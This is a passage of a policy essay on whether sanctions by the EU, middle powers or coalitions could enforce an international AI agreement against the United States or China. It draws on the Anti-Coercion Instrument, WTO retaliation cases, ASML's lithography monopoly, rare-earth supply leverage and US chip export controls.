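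China also has a broader regulation, which took effect in April 2026. China first used it against the EU, forbidding any organization or individual to assist an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835 Countering Unlawful Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Measures in Practice*, China's second use of it was also against an EU investigation. Debevoise thinks the regulation arguably applies outside China, though it is unclear what it would require of a company in Europe.

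China can also penalize individual American companies. In April 2025 it banned exports of goods with military uses to 16 of them, but it has suspended the ban until January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

For AI, these rules do more to keep trade going inside China than to bring in goods from abroad. China can order a bank in Shanghai to serve a sanctioned data center, but it cannot make TSMC ship a chip from Taiwan. A foreign supplier that has to choose between the Chinese and U.S. governments can close its Chinese office.

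### The Anti-Coercion Instrument and the Greenland dispute

The EU's newest means of retaliation is its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since late 2023. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 because of American pressure during Trump's first term and repeated confrontations with China, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*. The immediate cause was China's informal trade retaliation against Lithuania, as the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* explains. The instrument lets the EU restrict trade in goods and services, limit investment, exclude companies from public contracts and suspend some intellectual property rights.

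The procedure is slow. Von Daniels's figures add up to about a year if every stage takes its full time, although she thought a determined EU could act in four to six months. The Commission first has up to four months to examine whether another country is using or threatening trade or investment measures to influence a decision that belongs to the EU or a member state. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, must then agree that this is coercion. The Commission negotiates with the other country before imposing anything. Governments would find it harder to stop the countermeasures later, since by von Daniels's account 15 of them would have to vote against the Commission's proposal in a second round.

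On January 17, 2026, Trump threatened to impose a 10 percent tariff on eight European countries from February 1, rising to 25 percent in June, and to keep it in place until the United States could buy Greenland from Denmark. The countries were Denmark, Sweden, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Britain and Norway, all of which had sent small numbers of military personnel to the island (Reuters, *Trump's Greenland tariffs prompt calls for unprecedented EU counter-steps*, 2026). The think tank Bruegel (2026) found it difficult to imagine a clearer case of economic coercion.

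The Associated Press (2026) reported that President Macron of France wanted to use the instrument but most member states were skeptical. The six EU members on Trump's list were far short of the 15 they needed and had only a little over 40 percent of the EU's population. Von Daniels writes that governments held back for fear that the United States would stop supporting a ceasefire in Ukraine and that the dispute would ruin cooperation within NATO.

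The EU also had the faster option of reviving tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had shelved after a trade deal in 2025. Freshfields' *Greenland tariff threats* says the EU chose aircraft, motorcycles, jeans and other products to put political pressure on the United States at little cost to Europe.

Trump dropped the tariff threat on January 21, before the EU had used either option. The French Senate's note *L'instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026) reports that he cited new talks with NATO's secretary general. The prospect of retaliation may have helped, and Denmark kept Greenland. But Trump had not yet imposed the tariffs, so he gave up very little, and the talks allowed him to claim success.

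The EU had still not used the instrument by October, according to 张. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* suggests why. Of 27 episodes of economic pressure on EU members since 2016, none directly affected more than seven members. The other governments had to decide whether to risk retaliation on another member's behalf just to declare that coercion was taking place. GTPO proposes that the Commission make that finding and the governments decide on the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, agree that the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

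Even with a better procedure, the instrument would be unsuitable for punishing an AI violation. By training a forbidden model, the United States would break a promise, but it would not be using trade to force a decision on Europe. The EU could invoke the instrument only if Washington then retaliated against European sanctions. For the violation itself, the EU might use a tool that the Commission plans to propose on December 9, 2026. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) describes it as an emergency brake that would restrict access to the EU market before an investigation is complete. The Commission has China's exports in mind but says the tool will apply to any country.

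### When retaliation moved Washington

WTO rules offer a more orderly way to penalize the United States. A government that wins a case can retaliate up to an amount that arbitrators set.

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The EU and others won a WTO case against them, and the EU prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, including Florida citrus fruit and Carolina textiles. Bush cared about those states because he faced re-election in 2004. He lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, more than a year early, saying that they had served their purpose. American carmakers and other steel users had also been asking him to lift them because they raised costs.

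Brazil had a smaller market, so it planned to retaliate with more than tariffs. It had won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators set a formula that allowed it about $829 million of retaliation in 2010. Brazil announced higher tariffs on 102 American products, which would account for $591 million of that. It proposed to take the rest by suspending American patents and copyrights, which would have hurt drug companies and film studios while making their products cheaper for Brazilians.

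In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, less than a fifth of the damage Brazil could have done by retaliating. The agreement let Congress keep most of the subsidies until the next farm law. The payments stopped in 2013, and a year later Brazil ended the case in return for a final $300 million.

Antigua and Barbuda won its case too, but gained almost nothing. In 2005 the WTO ruled against American restrictions on the online gambling that Antigua's companies offered. Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million. Like Brazil, it could suspend intellectual property rights, but the United States warned that this would be piracy and would scare away investors. Antigua never suspended the rights, and more than a decade after the ruling it was still asking for compensation.

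All three had a favorable ruling, but the EU and Brazil succeeded partly because they could hurt politically influential American exporters. Antigua, with fewer than 100,000 people, could not. The United States could also meet the successful demands easily. Bush gave up a tariff that many American companies already disliked, and Congress kept most of its subsidies.

### National security and an AI violation

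A later dispute over steel suggests that the United States is less likely to back down when it invokes national security. In 2018 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on steel under a national security law. The EU retaliated against €2.8 billion of American goods, from whiskey to motorcycles, but the tariff stayed until President Biden replaced it with quotas in 2022. WTO panels ruled against the United States that December, but Biden's government rejected the rulings on the ground that no outsider may judge American security needs. Trump restored the tariff in 2025 and then doubled it. His fondness for tariffs explains some of the difference from 2003, but not Biden's rejection of the rulings.

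A favorable ruling would therefore be of little use against an American AI program. The United States can also keep a ruling from becoming final by appealing it, because it has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear a case since 2019. *Out of Control* notes that international judges check whether a government invokes security in good faith, but a government that feared losing an AI race to China would easily pass that test.

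The United States sometimes makes concessions even on what it calls security matters. Reagan gave way over the Soviet gas pipeline during the Cold War, and in 2025 China used pressure over minerals to win a delay in an American blacklist rule. In both cases, though, Washington only stopped interfering with what others bought and sold. An AI agreement would require it to stop one of its own programs, and few American companies would lobby for that the way steel users lobbied against Bush's tariffs.

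The tariffs that Europe has ready are also too small. The €93 billion list covers goods worth about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. Even if the United States lost all those sales, the damage *D* would not satisfy *qD* ≥ *G* for a government that valued the forbidden model at 1 percent of GDP.

The lesson that carries over best is the choice of targets. For an AI violation, the exporters with influence in Washington would include the companies that train the models. Europe could exclude the violator's models and cloud services from its market, which would reduce the income that pays for the next training run. It could start with the models, since European companies would struggle to replace American cloud services within a year. Europe would also do better to demand something limited, such as admitting inspectors or pausing one training run, because a president could agree to that and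 still claim to lead the world in AI.

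## Whether smaller states can sanction a superpower together

The third premise of the case against sanctions is that the coalition would split. If China or the United States breaks an AI agreement, most of the states left to enforce it are much smaller, and each has its own reasons to settle early. A state that controlled a strong enough chokepoint could impose sanctions without a coalition. The Netherlands is a good test of this possibility because the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

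### ASML's monopoly

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer circuits. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. A laser produces this light by hitting droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, guided by mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which is short enough to make chips down to about 7 nanometers. Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion machines.

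Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, traces ASML's monopoly partly to the United States. In the late 1990s, a research group founded by Intel admitted ASML but excluded Nikon and Canon because of trade tensions with Japan. ASML still builds its EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. The US government could therefore stop production of the machines, although this would hurt American chip designers along with everyone else.

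### The negotiations over sales to China

The Netherlands had already given in to the United States once. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* describes how American officials persuaded the Dutch prime minister in 2019 not to renew ASML's license to sell EUV machines to China, before the company had shipped any there.

The next dispute was over DUV machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and in June the Dutch began to require licenses for ASML's most advanced DUV models, but they then granted licenses that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales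 rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023.

In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some of ASML's older models if they contained any American parts. The Dutch revoked licenses for two of the newest models in January 2024, and in September they took over the licensing of the older ones, which ended the American claim.

Dylan's interviews with former American and Dutch officials suggest that the Dutch had less leverage than it appears. A senior American official called the October 2022 controls a "down payment", meaning that American companies had accepted losses first to win over the allies, and the Dutch gained months of extra sales. But according to the interviewees, the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch withdrew the extra licenses soon after Washington found out about them. The United States could also have from the start used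 its foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table".

The former American officials mostly cited the value of willing allies when they explained why they had not used the rule sooner. Some also feared that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None named Dutch retaliation as a reason.

### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power, a state with some weight in AI but far less than the United States or China, has leverage over either of them only under three conditions:

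1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand retaliation, including retaliation in other areas such as finance or defense, for long enough to matter.

The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. It probably fails the third, because the United States can also threaten its banks and its security.

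The interviews are good evidence of what American officials worried about, but weaker evidence for the three conditions. They cover one negotiation, in which the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American suppliers. The Dutch also had only some Chinese sales at stake, and a government that feared a catastrophe might take more risks. Because the Dutch failed to get leverage, their case cannot show that a state meeting all three conditions would get it. China's rare-earth controls in 2025 fit the conditions and won concessions, but China is a superpower.

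The second condition also seems too strict. By the inequality given earlier, a sanction can be worth imposing even if it hurts the sanctioning state more than the target. The third condition is harder to avoid, and a coalition's main purpose would be to meet it.

The Netherlands could not count on the rest of Europe either. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* disputes some analysts' view that American dependence on ASML gives Europe leverage, pointing out that export control is a national power in the EU and that Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* confirms that member states write and enforce their own controls. The Dutch have kept some freedom of action, however. In April 2026, CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* still objected that ASML sold and serviced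 equipment in China.

A Dutch embargo aimed at American AI would have to affect TSMC first, and it would not immediately stop the machines TSMC already has. The embargo would be much more powerful if Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined, because they could withhold chips, memory and materials at the same time.

### A proposed agreement among middle powers

In late 2025 two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed an agreement of this kind. It is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, and the organizations do not assume that either superpower will cooperate at first. Members would accept inspections like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.

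Members would impose heavier penalties if a state outside the inspection system crossed fixed red lines in AI research. They would begin with stricter export controls, go on to targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, and finally cut the violator off from their economies. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defense. All members would respond together whenever a red line was crossed, which is meant to make the penalties predictable and spread any retaliation across the group.

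The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, no member would have to risk confronting a superpower. The GDP threshold is easy to meet without the United States or China, since the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 30 percent of world GDP. But they have only about 9 percent of the world's population, and adding Brazil and Indonesia would raise that to about 15 percent. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries, which have less to withhold from an AI program and less money to endure a long dispute.

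The organizations accept that timing is critical, because even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was close and would bring it total victory.

### Whether sharing makes retaliation bearable

Sharing losses works well when the target punishes one small member. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in 2021, China stopped almost all imports from Lithuania for several months. *Avoiding Entanglement* (Mingey, Gormley and Wright, 2024) cites an estimate from Lithuania's central bank that the damage could reach 1.3 percent of GDP in 2023. That is a serious loss for Lithuania, but it is only about $1 billion, less than 0.01 percent of the EU's GDP. China's pressure on South Korea over an American missile defense system in 2017 cost South Korea up to 0.4 percent of its GDP, or around $6 billion, which a group of rich countries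 could also have covered.

Members would have to arrange to share the losses, though. If China used its export licenses to single out one member, the others would have to send that member money or goods. If China instead withheld rare earths from all of them, none would have any to spare. Some losses also cannot be shared. No fund could restore a Brazilian bank's access to the dollar or replace the American troops who help deter North Korea.

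Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, proposed the best-known plan for sharing the risk in *Collective Resilience* (2023). The victims of Chinese economic pressure would promise to retaliate together if China acts against any one of them, much as NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They would threaten to withhold goods that China buys mostly from them, and could also set up a fund to compensate the members that suffer most.

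China depends on smaller states for many goods, but the threat of withholding them is not very strong. Cha's *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, reports that the 18 countries China had targeted sold it more than $46 billion a year of goods for which they supplied over 70 percent of its imports. These goods include silver powder for solar panels, whiskey, and grass seed for soccer pitches, and their total value is about a quarter of 1 percent of China's GDP. Financial News' *Victor Cha Says 'Security with the U.S., Economy with China Is Over'* (2026) counts 589 product categories in which China's dependence is 70 percent or more, including the display panels it buys from South Korea. The threat of losing several of these goods at once might deter China from boycotting a member's salmon or wine, but it would be unlikely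 to deter China from pursuing a leading AI program unless Chinese factories could not run without some of them.

Drezner, whose work on the sanctions paradox appears earlier, doubts the plan would get that far. He expects China to test any such coalition at least once, so members could not count on avoiding the costs of retaliating. He also notes that few Asian governments want to choose between China and the United States. Katada (2026), in *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It*, adds that members would have to agree on who the aggressor was, that companies might not cooperate, and that collective retaliation could set off an economic arms race.

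An AI agreement would partly answer Katada's first objection, because it would define a violation in advance. The objection about companies is harder to answer. The Dutch government worked closely with ASML during the negotiations and was still surprised by how many machines the company had sold to China.

Cha designed collective resilience with the United States as a leading member. If the United States were the violator, the coalition would lose its largest economy and the dollar, and the United States could use both against it.

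### Pressing members one at a time

A superpower can pressure individual members of a coalition instead of confronting the whole group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that Washington would react even to a modest plan for middle powers to build AI together. Washington could put conditions on chip licenses, impose chip tariffs, or use its military ties to discourage governments from taking part. It has restricted foreign access to AI before. In June 2026, it ordered the American developer Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

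The United States is also trying to make its coalition exclusive. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning signatories that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. China's new AI cooperation organization was the immediate target, but the wording could also cover an agreement among middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

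The people who drafted the middle-power proposal acknowledge that the United States could press members separately and that their first version does not deal with this. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. A member then stays if

$$sR + b < F$$

where *R* is the total damage from retaliation, *s* is the member's share of it, *b* is whatever the target offers it to leave, and *F* is the penalty for leaving.

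Suppose ten equal coalition members face $100 billion of retaliation a year, split equally. A member that left would lose $15 billion, because the other nine would stop buying from it. The target keeps its total retaliation at $100 billion even if some members leave.

| Members left | Each member's share of retaliation | Penalty for leaving | Does a member stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.0 billion | $15.0 billion | Yes |
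| 9 | $11.1 billion | $13.3 billion | Yes |
| 8 | $12.5 billion | $11.7 billion | No |

Each departure increases the burden on the remaining members and weakens the penalty, because fewer members impose it. The target could buy out one member with a $6 billion trade deal and a second with a $3 billion deal, and the other eight would then leave without being paid. If the target instead reduced its retaliation in proportion to the number of members left, the coalition would survive the loss of two members.

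The example leaves out the reason for joining, which is to stop a dangerous AI program. A member that cared enough about this would stay even if the example's calculation favored leaving. But one small member's departure would hardly change the chance of success, so it might leave and hope that the others would stop the program without it.

Heavy penalties for members that leave might not be credible, because the remaining members would have to cut off a friendly country while already losing trade with a superpower. They would also scare off governments that were unsure about joining. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the plan is impossible to sell to such different governments because it offers no way out and large rewards for defecting. The drafters think only governments deeply worried about superintelligence would stay committed. A government that expected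 the United States to dominate it completely would have little reason to accept an American trade deal. Few governments appear to be that worried so far.

### Brazil, South Korea and Indonesia in a Taiwan crisis

Mingey and colleagues studied how three countries outside the G7 would respond if the United States and China both demanded their support in a crisis over Taiwan. They considered a moderate crisis with limited sanctions and a severe one with sweeping G7 sanctions on Chinese banks, both short of war. They based their predictions on trade data, past behavior and interviews with officials and experts.

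| Country | Ties with China | Record on earlier sanctions | Likely response in a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Sells it about 70% of its exported soybeans | Companies refused to refuel sanctioned ships and planes, but the country kept buying Russian diesel | Banks comply, while the government stays neutral |
| South Korea | Sells it about 20% of all exports | Joined financial sanctions on Russia in 2022, but got its chipmakers exempted from American controls on China | Complies with fewer exemptions and may add controls of its own |
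| Indonesia | Largest trading partner and a major investor in nickel | Treated Western sanctions on Russia in 2014 as a chance to export more | May comply further, but avoids restrictions of its own |

In a moderate crisis, all three countries would find it cheaper to keep trading with China. In a severe one, it would be cheaper to comply at least partly with American sanctions, because a bank that handled forbidden payments could lose access to the dollar. Harsher sanctions could therefore hold a coalition together better than mild ones. But the three countries would be complying out of fear rather than belief in the rule, and probably none would support the sanctions publicly.

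China probably would not punish them either. It has funded aid and loan projects abroad much more often than it has used economic coercion, and in a crisis it would want to show that it was still willing to trade. It could weaken the coalition just by continuing to buy soybeans and nickel. South Korea is the most likely of the three to face retaliation, because it is an American ally and might impose its own controls.

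The predictions for South Korea may already be out of date, since they were based on the government of Yoon Suk Yeol, who was more willing to use sanctions than his predecessors but lost office in 2025. An AI crisis would also differ from one over Taiwan, because Taiwan is not a central issue for any of the three, while a dangerous AI program would threaten them directly. However, they might be less convinced of that danger than they would be of a visible blockade.

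### The other superpower's part

The study implies that if the United States were the violator, the dollar would pull Brazil, South Korea and Indonesia away from the coalition. China could not replace the United States, because it could offer the coalition a large market and plenty of minerals but not leading-edge chips. Forethought, a research organization, argues that middle powers will have leverage over Washington only if they can credibly turn to China, even by selling it chipmaking equipment. That might work in a dispute over access to American models, but using it to enforce limits on AI would undermine those limits unless China had accepted them too and let inspectors check.

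If China is the violator, the coalition has much better prospects, provided the United States joins. American control of dollar payments would discourage companies and banks from breaking the sanctions, even where their governments wanted to stay neutral. A coalition against the United States would depend on its members' fear of the forbidden AI, and Washington could offer each member chips, models and protection in exchange for leaving.

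## How long control of a scarce input gives leverage

The fourth premise of the case against sanctions is that even a united coalition can't outlast its target, because the target will find other suppliers, build its own industry or finish the forbidden model before the shortage matters. But the target's leverage fades in the same way. If China answers sanctions by withholding rare earths, its customers will start replacing Chinese supplies.

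### Short-run and long-run substitution

In the first weeks of a shortage, a manufacturer can only use up its stocks, save the material for its most profitable products, or buy from someone with a surplus. Within a year or two, it can redesign the product to need less. New mines and refineries take longer. This is why estimates of the damage, such as the IMF's for rare earths, fall steeply after the first year.

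A supplier's leverage also fades faster than its market share. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply, so the difference between 95 and 85 percent is large. A standard formula illustrates this. Suppose one country supplies a share *s* of an input, and σ measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. If that country stops selling and the others keep their prices, the cost of the input rises by a factor of

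$$(1-s)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$$

| Share of the country that stops selling | Cost multiple when switching is hard (σ = 2) | Cost multiple when switching is easier (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The values of σ are invented, and the first months would be worse than the table shows because the remaining suppliers would raise their prices. Still, when switching is hard, buyers who reduce a supplier's share from 95 to 85 percent cut the cost multiple by two-thirds, so they can remove much of the supplier's leverage long before they can do without it.

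### How markets adapted after 2010

China cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, the year of its dispute with Japan. World prices rose by factors of 10 to 45, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). Prices stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed its restrictions after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

Buyers adapted long before many new mines opened. Smugglers took some rare earths out of China. Japanese manufacturers held inventories, and a few enlarged them during the crisis. Hitachi Metals found a way to make magnets with less dysprosium, and Toyota later developed a magnet that needed none. The switch to LED lighting reduced demand for yttrium. Some of the lost demand never returned, even after prices fell.

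Alfaro and colleagues searched the world's patents for inventions that used rare earths more efficiently or replaced them, and found a surge outside China after 2010. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths also did better than expected. Outside China, those one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage increased their export growth by an extra 0.35 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2018. Similar industries in China, where rare earths were plentiful, showed no such gain.

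Their economic model suggests why. In it, a Chinese export tax causes considerable losses in other countries if technology stays fixed, but those losses almost disappear if companies can redirect their research toward reducing their use of rare earths. But the export result compares industries within a country, so it doesn't show that the shortage made any country richer. Companies also had years to do the research, and they would not have that long in a dispute over a single training run.

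Japan had the strongest reason to find other suppliers. Solís and Tagami, in *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy*, report that China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 85 percent in 2009 to 58 percent in 2020. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* puts that share at 80 percent, but China's share of Japan's magnet imports at only a third. The two estimates of rare-earth imports may differ because they cover different years or products. By either estimate, Japan still bought most of its imported rare earths from China, despite trying to avoid doing so since 2010.

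### Why China still dominates refining

China made only about half of the world's permanent magnets two decades ago, and its share has nearly doubled since, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026). Until 2025 the only large plant separating rare earths outside China was the Australian company Lynas's refinery in Malaysia (Khaleej Times describes its supply chain).

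High prices had attracted new producers, but some failed when prices fell. Molycorp, which owned the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived with the help of its Japanese investors. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that mineral projects outside the leading countries cost from 20 to more than 150 percent more to build, and that refineries there cost about 50 percent more to run. Only one company outside China sells the machines for a process that improves the best magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

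Manufacturers could have afforded to keep the new producers in business, since even a tripling of rare-earth prices would add just 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. But a carmaker that paid extra for Australian metal would have had higher costs than a rival that bought from China, even though both would have had a more secure supply if Lynas survived. Each therefore had a reason to let others pay. Companies quickly cut their use of rare earths because doing so saved money, but they were slow to pay more to protect their supply.

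### Using leverage and keeping it

Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025) describes a game in which China chooses whether to restrict exports and the rest of the world chooses whether to invest in its own supply. If China restricts exports for several years, high prices pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, and China's dominance shrinks. If it lifts the restrictions after a few months, prices fall before the new plants open. Investors who expect this hesitate to build them, so China can apply pressure and keep most of its market.

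China's conduct in 2025 fits this account. Teer (2026) argues in *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* that China let exports recover in the second half of the year because a complete cutoff would have set off an all-out effort to replace Chinese supply. China also kept shipments low enough to limit stockpiling. High Chinese exports can threaten mining companies outside China as much as low ones can. In April 2026, dysprosium oxide cost about $2,000 a kilogram in North America, ten times the Chinese price. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) reports warnings that freer exports could make some American projects unprofitable.

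China preserves its leverage better by threatening to restrict exports than by restricting them, because its sales continue and rivals never get the high prices that a restriction would cause. In the trade war of 2019 and 2020, China threatened to restrict rare earths but did not, and other governments did little in response. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant country can even gain by committing to limits on its coercion, because others then have less reason to leave its network. An AI agreement could do this for chips by letting suppliers cut off a buyer only for a violation that the agreement defines.

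Once a country has used its leverage, it gains less from holding back, because buyers know it may cut them off again and some will pay for alternatives even while supplies are plentiful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* suggests that China may now want to win what concessions it can before the United States ends its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

### How long it takes to build a replacement

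The times below come from an average the IEA calculated in 2021, from CSIS, and from the dates companies announced for their own plants.

| What a state would have to build | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Average for major mines (IEA) | More than 16 years from discovery to first production |
| Heavy rare-earth refinery | Lynas in Malaysia (CSIS) | 14 years from Japan's investment in 2011 to the first dysprosium oxide in 2025 |
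| Magnet plant | MP Materials in Texas (company) | Nearly 3 years from groundbreaking to trial production |
| Leading-edge chip factory | TSMC's first Arizona plant (company) | About 3½ years from the start of construction to production |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography industry | ASML and its suppliers (company) | About 20 years from the research program of the late 1990s to mass production of chips |

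A government acting urgently could shorten some of these times. Exploration and permits take up much of a mine's 16-year lead time, and Lynas spent years refining only light rare earths because separating the heavy ones was unprofitable. War on the Rocks cites the American synthetic rubber program of the 1940s as proof that investment can move fast under extreme pressure. It expects the supply of light rare earths to respond quickly and that of heavy ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, to respond more slowly because they are harder to separate and have small markets.

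The chip factory's timeline also understates how long a country under embargo would need. TSMC already had a working process and could buy its machines, while the embargoed country would have to develop both.

### New mineral output since 2025

American production of rare-earth compounds and metals reached 8,900 tons in 2025, the most in decades, but CSIS calculates that this was only a third of what the country used. The United States imported another 18,100 tons, 71 percent of them from China. China still supplied almost half of American consumption in the year it restricted exports.

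Lynas began producing dysprosium oxide in May 2025. Under a new contract, Japan will receive 75 percent of the company's heavy rare-earth oxides and 5,000 tons a year of neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material, at no less than $110 a kilogram (Caixin Global, *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas Heavy Rare Earths*, 2026). The American government has promised MP Materials the same minimum price for ten years. Falling Chinese prices ruined producers after 2010, but with these guarantees they can no longer bankrupt Lynas or MP Materials. Japan's share also leaves Lynas with less heavy rare earth to sell to Europe.

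The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) estimates that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, and projects 70 percent by 2035 if planned plants open on time. In the table of cost multiples, a fall from 85 to 70 percent halves the effect of a cutoff when switching is hard. But dependence on China is above average at some stages. By 2035, existing and announced plants outside China would meet only about a quarter of refining needs there and less than a fifth of magnet demand. Teer also doubts that other countries can replace either the volume or the range of Chinese materials within a decade. China's mineral leverage is likely to weaken over the next ten years, but a coalition that imposed sanctions in 2027 would still face most of it.

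### Chinese AI under American chip controls

The US chip controls that began in October 2022 are the longest test of how a target copes without the best chips. They never banned all chip sales, so Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell to China. ICAS, a research institute in Washington, reports that the company earned $3.7 billion in China in one quarter of 2024, a third more than a year earlier.

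China has made capable chips without the banned machines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made using a 7-nanometer process and older ASML equipment. Making enough of them has been harder. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. SMIC remained far smaller than TSMC in 2026.

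Some of those Chinese chips also contained foreign parts. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix inside Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. American rules barred sales of these parts to Huawei, so its 2025 output depended partly on stockpiles that it could not easily refill.

Lithography is further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

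Smuggling made up some of the difference. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese developers also rented computing power abroad, which the American rule of November 2026 restricts.

American export controls on chips did not keep Chinese developers far from the frontier. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

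ICAS argues that the controls backfired by pushing China to build its own AI industry. It compares them to a 2011 American law that barred cooperation with China in space, after which China built its own space station. It also notes that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu more than doubled their capital spending, from 23 billion yuan in the first half of 2023 to 50 billion in the first half of 2024. That spending is weak evidence of self-sufficiency, since American technology companies were also spending far more and some of the Chinese money went to Nvidia. China had also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls.

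The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They were protecting domestic chipmakers from a return of cheap foreign supply, as the American price guarantee protects MP Materials.

Defenders say the controls bought time, and the small number of Chinese AI chips supports this view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls probably slowed China's accumulation of computing power while speeding up the growth of its chip industry from a low base.

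A seven-month lead is valuable in a commercial race, but if an agreement forbids a model because it might be catastrophic, a seven-month delay does little good unless governments use it to stop the project or make it safer. Ansari adds that meters built into AI chips, which could help inspectors enforce an agreement, would take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them.

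### Why a chip ban leaves installed chips running

Computing power comes from the chips already in data centers and grows as new ones are delivered. An embargo stops those deliveries, but the installed chips keep running.

Suppose a violator holds 30 of the world's 100 units of computing power when the embargo begins, and everyone else's 70 units double each year. After *t* years its share is

$$\frac{30}{30 + 70 \times 2^t}$$

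The share falls to 18 percent after one year and 10 percent after two. That would be a severe loss for a country that wanted to lead the world in AI or sell it to millions of customers. But the country's 30 units still run, apart from those that break down.

The chips a violator already has may become more useful during an embargo. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 30 units of computing power could do after two years what would take 240 at the start. Other countries would improve too, so the violator would still fall behind them, but it could reach a fixed level of dangerous capability that was out of its reach when the embargo began.

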